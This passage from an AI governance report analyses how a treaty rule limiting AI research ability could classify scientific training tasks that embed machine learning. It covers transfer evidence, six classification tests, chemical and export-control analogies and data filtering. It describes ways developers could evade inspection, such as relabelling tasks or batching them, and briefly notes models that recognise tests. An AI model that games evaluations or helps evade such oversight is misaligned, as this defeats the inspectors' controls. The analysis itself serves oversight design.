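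Practice on a hundred examples can therefore help an agent with much larger datasets, so a scientific task isn't harmless just because it is small. But none of these studies tested large-scale training. The competitions run on modest hardware, and tuning a small language model, as in *ML-AutoResearch*, is far from running a cluster.

AI research also involves small experiments, since developers fit scaling laws to small training runs before they start a large one. An agent that learned to design and interpret such experiments on a flow network could help with this work without managing a cluster. The objection is therefore stronger for engineers' work on large training runs than for researchers' work on new methods.

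### Which skills a rule would withhold

The exclusion rule is meant to limit AI research ability, and withholding model-building skill serves that purpose only if the agent doesn't already have the skill. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2026, which won medals in 77.3% of the Lite competitions without their training. A model at that level has less to learn from an ordinary surrogate task than the small models in most of these studies do.

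OpenAI's agents still do little high-level planning, so research judgement may be a more important skill to withhold. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) studied a similar skill in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. Their agent, Faraday, has to reproduce a figure from a published paper within an hour, using one-seventh of a graphics chip. It can't see the original figure and usually has to design a smaller version of the experiment that still tests the paper's claim. Another AI model scores the result on accuracy, method and honesty.

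Faraday was trained by reinforcement learning on 242 figures from machine learning papers. Falck and colleagues then tested it on 68 figures from papers that apply AI to science, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of them. It also scored higher on average than the same model without this training. Faraday leaves the programming to GPT-5.5, so it probably learned how to plan and check experiments. It was more likely than the other agents to implement the mechanism a paper described and to avoid shortcuts that would make its results look better.

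This is transfer from machine learning research to scientific uses of machine learning, but the argument for exclusion depends on transfer in the opposite direction. If research judgement carries over both ways, an agent could also develop it on scientific experiments that involve no machine learning. A rule aimed at that judgement would then have to cover much more than embedded machine learning.

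### An experiment with and without the machine learning step

No published study appears to have trained agents only on scientific tasks with embedded machine learning and then measured their AI research ability. A developer could do this by writing several hundred scientific problems in three versions and training a separate copy of the same model on each set. For the flow task, the versions might look like this:

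| Version | What the agent receives | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning present | 500 finished simulations and a neural network library | Design, train and debug a surrogate |
| Machine learning supplied as a tool | The same simulations and a function that fits a surrogate automatically | Choose the data, call the function and check its predictions against the physics |
| Machine learning absent | A slow simulator and no finished simulations | Make the simulator fast enough without training a model |

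Existing projects show that the second and third versions are practical. In one Connect the Dots environment, an agent must discover the equation behind a physical system. It chooses where and when to take measurements, then calls a ready-made tool for sparse regression, a method that looks for the few terms that best explain the data. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to problems involving partial differential equations without training a neural network to act as the simulator.

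For a fair comparison, the three sets need the same number of tasks and attempts and similar starting pass rates, and each copy needs the same amount of computation. If agents passed 30% of the attempts in one set and almost none in another, the first would provide far more training signal, so the developer would need to adjust the problems until the pass rates were similar.

All three copies would then take the same AI research tests, such as finding the fault in a failed training run or training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The tests should use a harness that none of the copies trained in, so that familiarity with the format isn't mistaken for skill. A test of ordinary programming would show whether any improvement was specific to AI research.

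Let A be a copy's average score on the AI research tests. The contribution of the machine learning step is then A(present) − A(absent). To judge its size, the developer could train a fourth copy on tasks that are undisputedly machine learning engineering and calculate

share = [A(present) − A(absent)] / [A(engineering) − A(absent)]

A share near 1 would mean scientific tasks teach about as much AI research skill as the tasks the rule is meant to exclude, and a share near 0 would mean the machine learning step adds almost nothing. The calculation makes sense only if the engineering tasks produce a clear gain.

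The tests would have to be much larger than MLE-bench Lite. If two copies each succeed on about 30% of n independent attempts, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n). With 22 attempts each, that is about 14 percentage points, which would hide most plausible effects. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 670 attempts per copy. Reinforcement learning also gives somewhat different results each time it is run, so the developer should repeat the training at least a few times for each version.

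If the copy that trained networks did clearly better than both the tool copy and the solver copy, the argument for counting these tasks would be sound, at least for models of that strength. If all three improved equally over the original model, the benefit would come from practice at long computational tasks in general, and a model would still gain it from tasks without machine learning. The tool copy might even be worse at training networks than the original model, if it came to depend on the fitting function as the grid-world agent came to depend on its list of actions.

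## Tests for sorting the tasks, tried on hard cases

Until someone runs that experiment, an inspector who has to apply the exclusion rule needs a test that gives an answer for each task. There are at least six candidates:

1. Technique: exclude a task if the agent trains a neural network or computes gradients with automatic differentiation software.
2. Purpose: exclude a task that involves machine learning, unless its goal is a scientific result.
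3. Score: exclude a task if the verifier measures the quality of a trained model, but allow it if the verifier checks a result without regard to how the agent got it.
4. Share of work: exclude a task if more than a quarter of the agent's actions in successful attempts go into building, training or debugging a model.
5. Product: exclude a task if what the agent produces could help someone train general-purpose AI.
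6. Measured effect: exclude a set of tasks if training an agent on them raises its scores on AI research tests by more than a set amount.

No published proposal appears to apply any of these tests to training environments. The purpose and product tests adapt Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which permits research on specific applications but restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI. The other four tests were devised for comparison, and the one-quarter figure in the share test is arbitrary.

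The provision most like the technique test is Article IV of the same treaty. Training runs of more than 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list, and US and Chinese inspectors would check the training code before a run began. The treaty's definition of frontier methods includes network designs, optimizers, data selection and training algorithms, but not prompting, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. A biologist training a protein model above that limit would therefore need an approved optimizer, just as a language model developer would. But Article IV also lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for fields such as medical technology, so it combines a technique test with a size limit and a purpose test.

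The share and measured-effect tests resemble two limits that Scher suggests for AI models: a 5% cap on code in the training data and a ceiling on AI research scores. Both limits apply to a whole model, which is easier to assess than the contribution of one set of tasks. Even so, Scher notes that evaluators have no reliable methods for models that can recognise a test. The score test does not obviously resemble any published rule.

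### Eight tasks under six tests

The table applies the tests to eight tasks. It lists what each verifier checks, because the score test depends on that. The last column contains predictions, since nobody has measured the effect of any of these tasks on AI research ability.

| Task and what the verifier checks | Technique | Purpose | Score | Share of work | Product | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
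| Differentiable cosmology solver with no network; agreement with CLASS | Exclude | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Probably allow |
| Surrogate for the flow around an obstacle; velocity maps against hidden answers | Exclude | Allow | Allow | Exclude | Allow | Depends on the agent |
| Fine-tuning an interatomic potential; the network's errors on new molecules | Exclude | Allow | Exclude | Exclude | Allow | Depends on the agent |
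| Weather model with a neural component and a ready-made solver; forecasts against past weather | Exclude | Allow | Allow | Exclude | Allow | Depends on the agent |
| Pretraining a transformer on protein sequences; the network's loss on new sequences | Exclude | Allow | Exclude | Exclude | Depends on the wording | Probably exclude |
| Learned optimizer for atomic structures; how well it works on new clusters | Exclude | Allow | Exclude | Exclude | Depends on the wording | Probably exclude |
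| Calling a ready-trained structure predictor; the structure against a measured one | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Probably allow |
| Solving an equation by any method; the solution against a hidden reference | Depends on the attempt | Allow | Allow | Depends on the attempt | Allow | Depends on the attempt |

All six tests give the same result only for the structure predictor, and even that depends on how the tests are worded. AlphaFold 2's code uses JAX, so an inspector who searched only for gradient software would flag the task even if the agent had computed no gradients.

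The purpose test allows all eight tasks, so it can't be used to decide which scientific tasks are machine learning engineering. It is based on the assumption that none of them are.

Only the technique test excludes the cosmology solver, and only because of its clause about gradient software. Without that clause, the test would allow the solver and the ocean models whose adjoint code comes from automatic differentiation. It would then be the same as the activity definition with a cutoff at neural networks.

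The score test separates two tasks that involve much the same work. In both the flow task and the interatomic potential task, the agent prepares simulation data, trains a network and fixes whatever goes wrong. But the agent hands in velocity maps for the flow task and the network itself for the potential task. If the flow task required the network instead, the score test would exclude it, although the agent might spend its two hours the same way. The difference still matters, because an agent that only has to hand in maps can speed up a conventional simulator instead of training a network. The score test finds tasks in which machine learning is optional, though most agents may still use it.

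*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* describes a real environment of this kind. Its prompts give the language model an equation and the required format for the program, but no numerical method. The reward is

R = V × e^(−E/T₁) × e^(−D/T₂)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the relative error against a hidden reference solution. D compares how closely the program's solution and the reference satisfy the equation, and T₁ and T₂ set how quickly the reward falls. If T₁ were 0.1 and D were zero, the reward would be 0.90 for an error of 1% and 0.14 for an error of 20%. A finite-difference program and a neural network with the same E and D would get the same reward.

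In practice, the model wrote conventional solvers. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had it imitate programs covering 71 standard numerical schemes, so it tried and improved those methods. An agent that had first imitated programs for training physics-informed networks, which need no solved examples, might have trained networks in the same environment. The technique and share tests would then exclude the environment for the original model and allow it for the other agent.

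For the protein transformer and the learned optimizer, the result of the product test depends on whether "what the agent produces" includes the code it writes. Both finished products are narrow, but the code that trains the transformer would work on English text with few changes, and someone could reuse much of the optimizer's outer loop for neural networks. Whether or not the test counts code, it leaves out the more skilled agent, which is what the developer keeps.

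### What each test gets wrong

The exclusion rule is meant to limit AI research ability, so a test is wrong if it excludes a task that teaches little of that ability or allows one that teaches a lot. The table gives an example of each mistake, based on judgement about what the agent would practise.

| Test | Wrongly excludes | Wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Writing a differentiable cosmology solver | Working out from the logs why a language model's training run failed |
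| Purpose | Forecasting a bakery's sales with a ready-made fitting function | Pretraining a transformer on protein sequences |
| Score | Running quantum calculations that a fixed program then uses to train and score an interatomic potential | Most of the competitions in MLE-bench |
| Share of work | A ten-step analysis in which three steps fit a small standard network | A 500-step attempt that includes 100 steps of debugging a training run across many chips |
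| Product | Simulating the airflow in a data centre to improve its cooling | Fine-tuning an interatomic potential, for an agent that still botches its training runs |
| Measured effect | Repairing an ocean simulator | A large set of machine learning tasks that a developer submits in small batches |

The score test's mistake about MLE-bench is the most damaging one in the table. That benchmark's scoring program receives only the agent's predictions, so a score test applied only to the verifier would allow the tasks that OpenAI chose to measure machine learning engineering. An inspector could correct this by treating accurate predictions as evidence of a good model. But the test would then exclude the flow task even for agents that write conventional solvers, and it would exclude the engineering problem that PhysicsX's agents solved by rebuilding the simulator.

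The result of the share test depends on what the inspector counts. Suppose an attempt at the flow task has 60 actions, and 30 of them (50%) involve the network. Training might take 90 of the 120 minutes (75%), and the training script might make up 2,000 of the 10,000 words the agent wrote (20%). With the limit at a quarter, the inspector would allow the task if counting words but exclude it if counting actions or minutes.

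A developer could also lower the share of actions spent on the network by adding other work to the task. If the network takes 30 of 60 actions, adding a literature review that takes 90 more would lower its share from 50% to 20%. The agent would still do, and learn from, all the work on the network.

Someone would also have to label the actions, possibly millions of them. One of Scher's 28 mechanisms is to have an AI system screen an organisation's code and report only what matters for compliance. The same approach could work for trajectories. But Scher warns that the developer might trick the reviewing system, and that outsiders would need to know the review had covered all the relevant code.

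### Measuring the effect directly

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI training based on what the finished system can do, which is also what a measured-effect test depends on. They chose limits on computing instead because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training.

The ocean simulator example comes from *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which turned 27 collections of scientific code into training environments. In nearly all of the 2,812 tasks, the agent has to repair or complete a program, such as a simulator of plasmas, oceans or stars. The verifier runs the program and checks the physics. Three models were trained to imitate successful attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of their scores rose on tests unrelated to science. A model with four billion weights improved by 11 percentage points at fixing JavaScript programs, and one with nine billion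 went from 24% to 58% at alphabetizing words.

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. Geng and colleagues highlighted 15 comparisons because each had shown a gain of at least three points, and when they repeated some of them with new questions, one score fell. The benchmarks covered coding, reasoning and general knowledge, not AI research. But if practice on an ocean simulator makes an agent a better programmer, it could also raise the agent's AI research scores by more than the allowed amount. A measured-effect test would then exclude a task in which the agent trains no model. That would be a mistake if the rule should cover only machine learning, but not if it should cover anything that improves AI research ability.

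The result of the test can also depend on how the developer trains the model. When Geng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the repair tasks, they at first treated attempts that ran out of time or space as ordinary failures. The model learned to write less at each step, and its reward rose briefly before falling below its starting level. They then stopped using the unfinished attempts to adjust the weights. With that change, the average reward on 14 unseen repairs to a plasma simulator rose from 0.36 to 0.86. A developer who wanted a set of tasks to pass could therefore test it with a poor training method and truthfully report no improvement.

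A developer could also get around the test by splitting the tasks into batches. Suppose the limit is one percentage point, and 1,000 tasks together raise an agent's AI research score by five points. If the gain is spread evenly, each of ten batches raises the score by half a point and passes. Catching this would require very large tests. If agents succeed on about 30% of attempts, reducing the standard error of a comparison to half a point takes 16,800 attempts per copy of the agent. The inspector could instead test all the tasks the developer plans to use together, but would not learn which ones to remove.

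### Giving an ordinary task a scientific label

The purpose test is the easiest to evade, because the person who writes the task also writes down its purpose. *ML-AutoResearch* defines a machine learning task as a set of four parts:

T = (q, d, C, V)

Here q is the description, d the dataset, C the starter code and V the scoring procedure. A crude relabelling changes only q and the names in d. For example, a developer could rename the columns of a house-price dataset as properties of a mineral, with price becoming hardness. The agent would do the same work as before. An inspector could catch this by asking where the measurements came from.

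A better relabelling uses real scientific data. Suppose the original task is to train a small transformer to predict the next character in English text, using 26 letters and a space. The score is the average loss on new text:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the character that came next. The developer replaces the text with protein sequences, which use an alphabet of 20 amino acids. In the code, the number of possible characters changes from 27 to 20. The formula for the score stays the same, although the pass mark has to move, because a network that guesses at random would have a loss of ln 27 ≈ 3.30 on the English text and ln 20 ≈ 3.00 on the proteins. The new description reads "learn which protein sequences occur in nature".

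That description is accurate, since biologists do train such networks and the sequences are real. An inspector who accepted a genuine scientific goal as sufficient would have to allow the task, even though the agent practises almost exactly what it would have practised on English text. The purpose test can therefore fail even when everyone is honest, so it is hard to fix by punishing false labels.

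Relabelling could also be automated. The pipeline in *ML-AutoResearch* already uses a language model to write tasks around datasets from Hugging Face, a website that hosts public data and models. A developer could limit the pipeline to scientific datasets and produce hundreds of tasks that would pass a purpose test. GPT-4o's results on MLE-bench barely changed when researchers stripped down the competition descriptions, which suggests that the new labels wouldn't hurt the agent's performance.

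The technique, share and measured-effect tests are immune to this kind of relabelling, because an inspector doesn't need the description to apply them.

### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

A similar choice between purpose and technique arose in older rules on dual-use goods, which have both peaceful and military uses. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) gives member states the right to make and use them for purposes the treaty doesn't prohibit.

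The Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC* gives Article II's definition of a chemical weapon in full. The definition covers every toxic chemical except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The method of production is explicitly irrelevant, so the definition contains no technique test.

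Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A waterworks may buy chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army plans to gas people with it. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, gives the example of tear gas. Police may use it at home, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The treaty also lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what governments must declare and inspectors must check, but a chemical can be a weapon without being on any of them.

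Under the treaty's principle of consistency, as the OPCW calls it, the type and amount of a chemical must fit the use its owner claims. For example, a laboratory can't justify a warehouse full of nerve agent by saying it is testing gas masks.

A share test also has a precedent. A factory that produces one of the most tightly controlled chemicals as an unavoidable by-product doesn't count as a weapons factory if the chemical makes up no more than 3% of its total product and the factory accepts declaration and inspection. A chemist can measure that percentage by weighing the output, whereas the share of machine learning in a trajectory depends on the unit of measurement.

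### "Specially designed" in US export control

US export rules give more weight to what an item can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods. Some entries are purely technical, such as one covering valves that are at least 5 millimetres in size, have a particular type of seal and are made of certain metals. Other entries cover anything "specially designed" for a controlled use, and BIS's *Part 772* defines that phrase in two stages.

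An item initially meets the definition of "specially designed" if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function in the entry. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded radio signal that someone could use to set off explosives. The opener has a short range and simple coding, so it isn't specially designed for detonation, whereas a device with a long range, advanced coding and signals specific to blasting caps would be.

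The second stage releases some of the items that the first one caught. Screws, washers and springs are released whatever their use, as are parts and software that the maker developed with no particular product in mind. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain that these releases don't apply to finished products or materials, so only the first stage matters for them.

To claim the general-use release, the maker needs documents from the time of development, such as contracts, design papers or marketing plans, that show what it intended. The separate rules for military goods have the same requirement. According to *§ 120.41 Specially designed* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, officials can also infer that a maker knew about a use from a "willful avoidance of facts".

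An exclusion rule could adopt this requirement to make relabelling riskier. If a developer's contract was for practice in language model training and the supplier delivered tasks about proteins, the contract would be evidence against the scientific label. The requirement wouldn't help with a developer who honestly wanted protein tasks.

The garage door opener also suggests how to treat embedded machine learning. Just as the opener shares some properties with a detonator, a small flow surrogate shares some with language model training, but it lacks others, such as the need to coordinate many chips. Pretraining a large transformer on proteins shares nearly all of them. A rule based on this comparison would probably cover the transformer but not the surrogate.

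### Where the comparisons fail

The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on what a chemical's owner intends to do with it. The owner of a training environment intends to train an agent and usually has no use for the scientific result. If an inspector checked whether the number of flow networks produced was consistent with a scientific purpose, they would find that fluid dynamics needs none from such an environment. A faithful copy of the criterion would therefore have to examine why the developer is training the agent. The developer could truthfully reply that it wants a better assistant for scientists, but the same agent could also work on language models.

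Export-control rules release general-purpose parts, such as ordinary screws, because these parts reveal nothing about weapons and give weapons makers little advantage. Copying that release into the exclusion rule would create a different problem, because more general tasks are more worrying here. The rule would allow a task that teaches an agent how to train any network, which is a greater concern than one that teaches it to tune a single setting for one equation.

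The "peculiarly responsible" standard also relies on a list that describes controlled performance in detail, so an engineer can compare the opener's range and coding with those of a detonator. Nobody has written a comparable list of properties that make a task good practice for AI research, and the mixed evidence on transfer gives little basis for one.

Finally, governments can count and destroy chemical weapons and refuse a licence for a particular shipment, but an inspector who discovers a mistaken classification a year later can't remove the skill from every copy of the agent.

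Both systems use more than one test. The Convention uses lists to decide what to inspect and purpose to decide what is a weapon, while the export rules start with technical properties and then consider what the maker intended. An exclusion rule could similarly use network training to select tasks for review and a different test to decide the outcome. The second test would be hard to choose, because a purpose test would exempt every scientific task from the exclusion.

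### The case for a broad rule and the case for a narrow one

Any of these tests will make mistakes, so the choice depends partly on which mistakes are worse. Let p be the probability that a task teaches substantial AI research ability. Let M be the harm from allowing a task that does, and B the harm from excluding one that doesn't. Excluding the task is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)B, or

p > B / (B + M)

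The cutoff for excluding a task is 10% if a mistaken permission is nine times as harmful as a mistaken exclusion, and 75% if a mistaken exclusion is three times as harmful as a mistaken permission. So two people who both think there is a 30% chance that the flow task teaches substantial AI research ability could disagree about whether to exclude it.

A broad rule would exclude any task in which the agent trains a neural network. Its supporters rely mainly on M. A mistaken exclusion is easy to reverse, since the developer can use the task next year, while a skill that has entered the model's weights is hard to remove. And if surrogate tasks turn out to teach AI research, a rule that allowed one of them will have allowed thousands. Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning for their limits on computing. They argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows how much training makes an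 AI system dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

The small size of scientific networks also doesn't determine whether training them counts as machine learning engineering. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Experiments on that scale would fit in a scientific training environment. A broad rule is also comparatively easy to check, because network training leaves traces in the code and the trajectory that relabeling doesn't remove.

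A narrow rule would exclude only tasks that involve general-purpose AI or methods for training it, such as language model speedruns and general learned optimizers. Its supporters think that for most scientific tasks, B is large and p and M are small. M should include only ability that an agent wouldn't gain otherwise, and an agent could learn much of the necessary programming from tasks that even a broad rule allows. A broad rule might therefore block a lot of science while slowing AI research only slightly.

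Scher and colleagues choose a narrow rule for research topics, even though they want to halt progress towards superintelligence. They also concede that the treaty's definition of AI may be too broad, and say it shouldn't cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. Their example only partly supports a narrow rule, because Article VIII governs research by people rather than the training of agents.

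The strength of each case varies by task. M is probably small for an ordinary flow surrogate and an agent that already wins medals in most of the easier MLE-bench competitions, which favours the narrow rule. But even a strong agent may have much to learn about keeping a run going when it pretrains a protein transformer across hundreds of chips, and language model developers need the same skill. A narrow rule based only on the finished network would allow that task.

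## What exclusion would cost, and ways to alter a task instead

A broad rule is harder to defend if excluding harmless tasks does a lot of damage. For scientific tasks, the damage depends on how much of science involves training a model and how much worse agents would do that work without practice.

### How common machine learning is in science

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques. Publications that mention at least one make up 6% of engineering, 5% of neuroscience and 3% of medicine. These figures understate current use because they are averages over the whole period, but they also count linear regression, which a rule with a cutoff at neural networks would not exclude. For 2025 alone, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts about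 80,150 AI publications in the natural sciences, 26% more than in 2024 and between 5.8% and 8.8% of output, depending on the field.

Abstracts often leave out methods. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) used a language model to read the methods sections of about 350,000 *PLOS ONE* articles. In the physical sciences and engineering, 17.0% of the articles used AI methods, but a search of abstracts found only 5.0%. In the life sciences, the figures were 7.1% and 1.6%. *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly quantitative work, so the full-text figures are probably too high for science as a whole. The counts don't separate out computational physics, chemistry or biology, where the share is presumably higher.

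Many scientists also adapt existing models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) estimates that researchers customized a foundation model in 20,700 papers in 2023. Customization was growing by 68% a year in chemistry and 63% in physics. Much of this is fine-tuning, which a broad rule would exclude.

### A rough estimate of the loss

An agent that never practised these tasks in reinforcement learning would still have learned a good deal about them from the text and code in its earlier training. But practice helps weaker models a lot. In Du and colleagues' experiment, it raised the medal rate by about 35 percentage points. Practice on other tasks may be a poor substitute, since most of the gains in Xi and colleagues' experiments didn't carry over to other environments.

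Strong agents would probably lose less from excluding these tasks, though the evidence is weak. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Du and colleagues' model without their training, but OpenAI may have trained it on similar tasks, so its score doesn't show how a strong agent would do without practice.

If s is the share of scientific tasks that involve training a model, then

loss = s × (success rate with practice − success rate without)

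If s is between 5% and 17%, the two *PLOS ONE* figures for the physical sciences, and the gap is 35 points, exclusion would mean about 2 to 6 fewer successes in every 100 scientific tasks. If the gap is only 5 points, the loss would be less than one success per 100. These estimates treat papers as if they were tasks, but a paper that uses a network also involves plenty of other work, so the real loss could be smaller. It would also be smaller wherever the agent could write a conventional program that works as well.

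Exclusion would mainly remove problems without a usable equation, such as labelling satellite images or predicting brain activity, where the best programs in Aygün and colleagues' search were neural networks.

### Withholding one subject from a model

The closest tests of whether a developer can take out machine learning and keep the science around it are experiments that remove a subject from a language model's pretraining text.

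In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two of the 6,178 technical terms they had compiled.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
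| Weapons-related biology, without seeing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 50% |

The filtered models' ignorance also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the withheld material. But the list of blocked terms, which included "bioinformatics", was imprecise. On one test set it caught 98% of the target documents, while 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else.

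Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more narrowly, withholding medicine while trying to keep biology in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Only about half the tokens in the documents they classed as medical were medical, so they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology than an unfiltered model and no worse in other sciences.

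Filtering has worked in scientific models too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how EvolutionaryScale left many viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open, the public version of its protein model. The model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse at predicting them in other proteins.

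Machine learning is probably harder to separate from physics than medicine is, so a developer who withheld it would probably also weaken a model's physics. A classifier can learn that "insert the catheter" is medical, but it may struggle to tell a fluid solver from a training script, because both contain gradients, step sizes and squared errors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how to filter closely intertwined abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems, as an open question.

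An exclusion rule also differs in timing, because it would apply during reinforcement learning, after the model has read machine learning textbooks and code. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. *DETER* (2026), which tests a way of suppressing a subject throughout pretraining, also cites evidence that earlier interventions generally hold up better against later fine-tuning.

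Reinforcement learning also teaches habits more than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Lowering the learning rate when the loss diverges is a behaviour, and an agent could learn the habit of checking and restarting from many kinds of task. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also use the withheld knowledge when it appeared in their context, and an agent can usually look up a library's documentation. So the results from filtering text probably overstate how much machine learning skill an exclusion rule would remove.

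Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. For scientific agents, this would spare vetted scientists most of the loss. But the exclusion rule is meant to limit AI research, and the company that trained the capable model is the one most able to use it for that research.

### Changing what the agent receives

A developer could also keep a task and reduce the machine learning practice in it, for example by supplying a trained surrogate as a tool. In the flow task, the agent would get a function that takes a shape and returns a velocity map. The original task would then be too easy, because every attempt could succeed by calling the function 100 times, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. The developer would need a harder question, such as which shape causes the least drag, and a surrogate that is unreliable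 for some shapes. The agent could then learn to check that as much water leaves the channel as enters it, and to save its slow simulator runs for doubtful cases.

Scientists who use deep learning rarely just call a finished tool. In *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026) identified 4,656 natural-science papers that used deep learning, of which 39% reused a pretrained model. About 70% of the papers that reused a model adapted it to a different task. Only 17% of them, or about 7% of all the deep learning papers, deployed it in other software, which is the category closest to calling a finished tool.

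A supplied surrogate can also make it easier to train another network, because the agent can use it to label training data. At 0.05 seconds a call, the agent could label 144,000 shapes in two hours, compared with the 500 examples in the original task. The agent has little reason to do this unless the surrogate is too inaccurate to pass, but limiting the number of calls would be a sensible precaution.

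The developer could instead lock the training script, including the layers, the loss and the step size, and let the agent choose only the data. The agent would still learn which simulations are worth running, whether they cover both thin and thick obstacles, and whether the units and the channel walls are right. It could no longer give the wake more weight in the loss, so it would lose some practice in physics too. Choosing data is a large part of machine learning engineering, so this change would remove less machine learning practice than it seems to. If the script crashes on unusual data, the agent may still debug it. Running the script on a separate machine that accepts only data would stop the agent from editing it, but not from writing its own training script.

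Removing the training libraries is the simplest alteration and probably the weakest. A small network needs only matrix arithmetic. With one hidden layer h = σ(W₁x) and the prediction ŷ = W₂h, the gradients of the squared error L = ‖ŷ − y‖² are

∂L/∂W₂ = 2(ŷ − y)hᵀ

∂L/∂W₁ = [2W₂ᵀ(ŷ − y) ⊙ σ′(W₁x)]xᵀ

where σ′ is the derivative of σ and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An agent can write this in a few lines, and it would then be practising backpropagation itself instead of calling a library. Aygün and colleagues' system did something similar when it wrote its own boosted trees. Removing libraries works better when only a large network would be accurate enough, because home-made code would be too slow. An agent that turns to a conventional solver then learns numerical analysis. But science loses more than networks. Without JAX or a similar library, Claude would have had to write the derivatives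 for its cosmology solver by hand.

### Changing what the training reinforces

The developer can also leave the agent's tools unchanged and score only the domain steps. In the flow task, the verifier could check whether the agent set the right conditions at the walls and the inlet, but not how accurate the maps are. The agent would learn mainly about those conditions, though the task might still involve machine learning.

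Suppose four of eight attempts handle the walls correctly and score 1, while the others score 0. The advantages are then +1 and −1. Suppose also that four of the eight train the network well. If the two skills are unrelated, two of those four score 1 and two score 0, so their advantages cancel. But careful attempts may tend to do both well. If three of the four score 1, good network training gets an average advantage of +0.5, and the update strengthens it even though the verifier doesn't check it.

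Scoring this way also removes the usual test of scientific work, whether the result is right. An agent could learn to state the correct wall conditions and still submit useless maps.

The remaining option is to leave the model-building part of a trajectory out of the update. The agent does the whole task as usual, so no realism is lost. In simplified form, the update increases

J(θ) = Σ mₜ · A · ln p_θ(wₜ | everything before it)

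where wₜ is the t-th token the agent wrote, A is the attempt's advantage, and mₜ is 0 for tokens that belong to model building and 1 for the rest. This suits tasks where the agent chooses the method, because the developer can set mₜ after seeing what the agent did.

Rathi and Radford tested the same idea in pretraining, calling it loss masking. The medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. This suppressed medical knowledge, but for their largest model, reversing the suppression took only about a quarter as much further training as it did after complete removal.

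Masking would probably let more machine learning skill through in an agent, because the same weights produce the physics and the model building, so an update that improves one can improve the other. Someone also has to label steps that involve both, such as balancing the loss of a physics-informed network. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering more aggressively helped, but it somewhat reduced performance in the subjects they wanted to keep. A developer must also decide whether to mask the sentence in which the agent chooses to train a network. Leaving it in teaches the agent when machine learning is the right tool, which is useful to both chemists and AI researchers.

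Masking can also limit how much a weak agent improves. If the agent trains the network well in 20% of attempts and handles the walls correctly in 90%, it succeeds in 18%. If masking keeps the first figure at 20%, the success rate can't rise above 20% even if the agent handles the walls correctly every time. The developer could instead have a second model, which isn't being trained, build the networks. Falck and colleagues' agent already leaves its programming to GPT-5.5 in this way.

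*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) suggests another possibility, which is to steer what a model learns about a subject into one part of the network and remove that part later. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did, and labelling errors affected it less. If the method worked in reinforcement learning, an agent could use its model-building skill throughout training and the developer could remove the skill at the end, but that is speculative.

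### What inspectors would need to see

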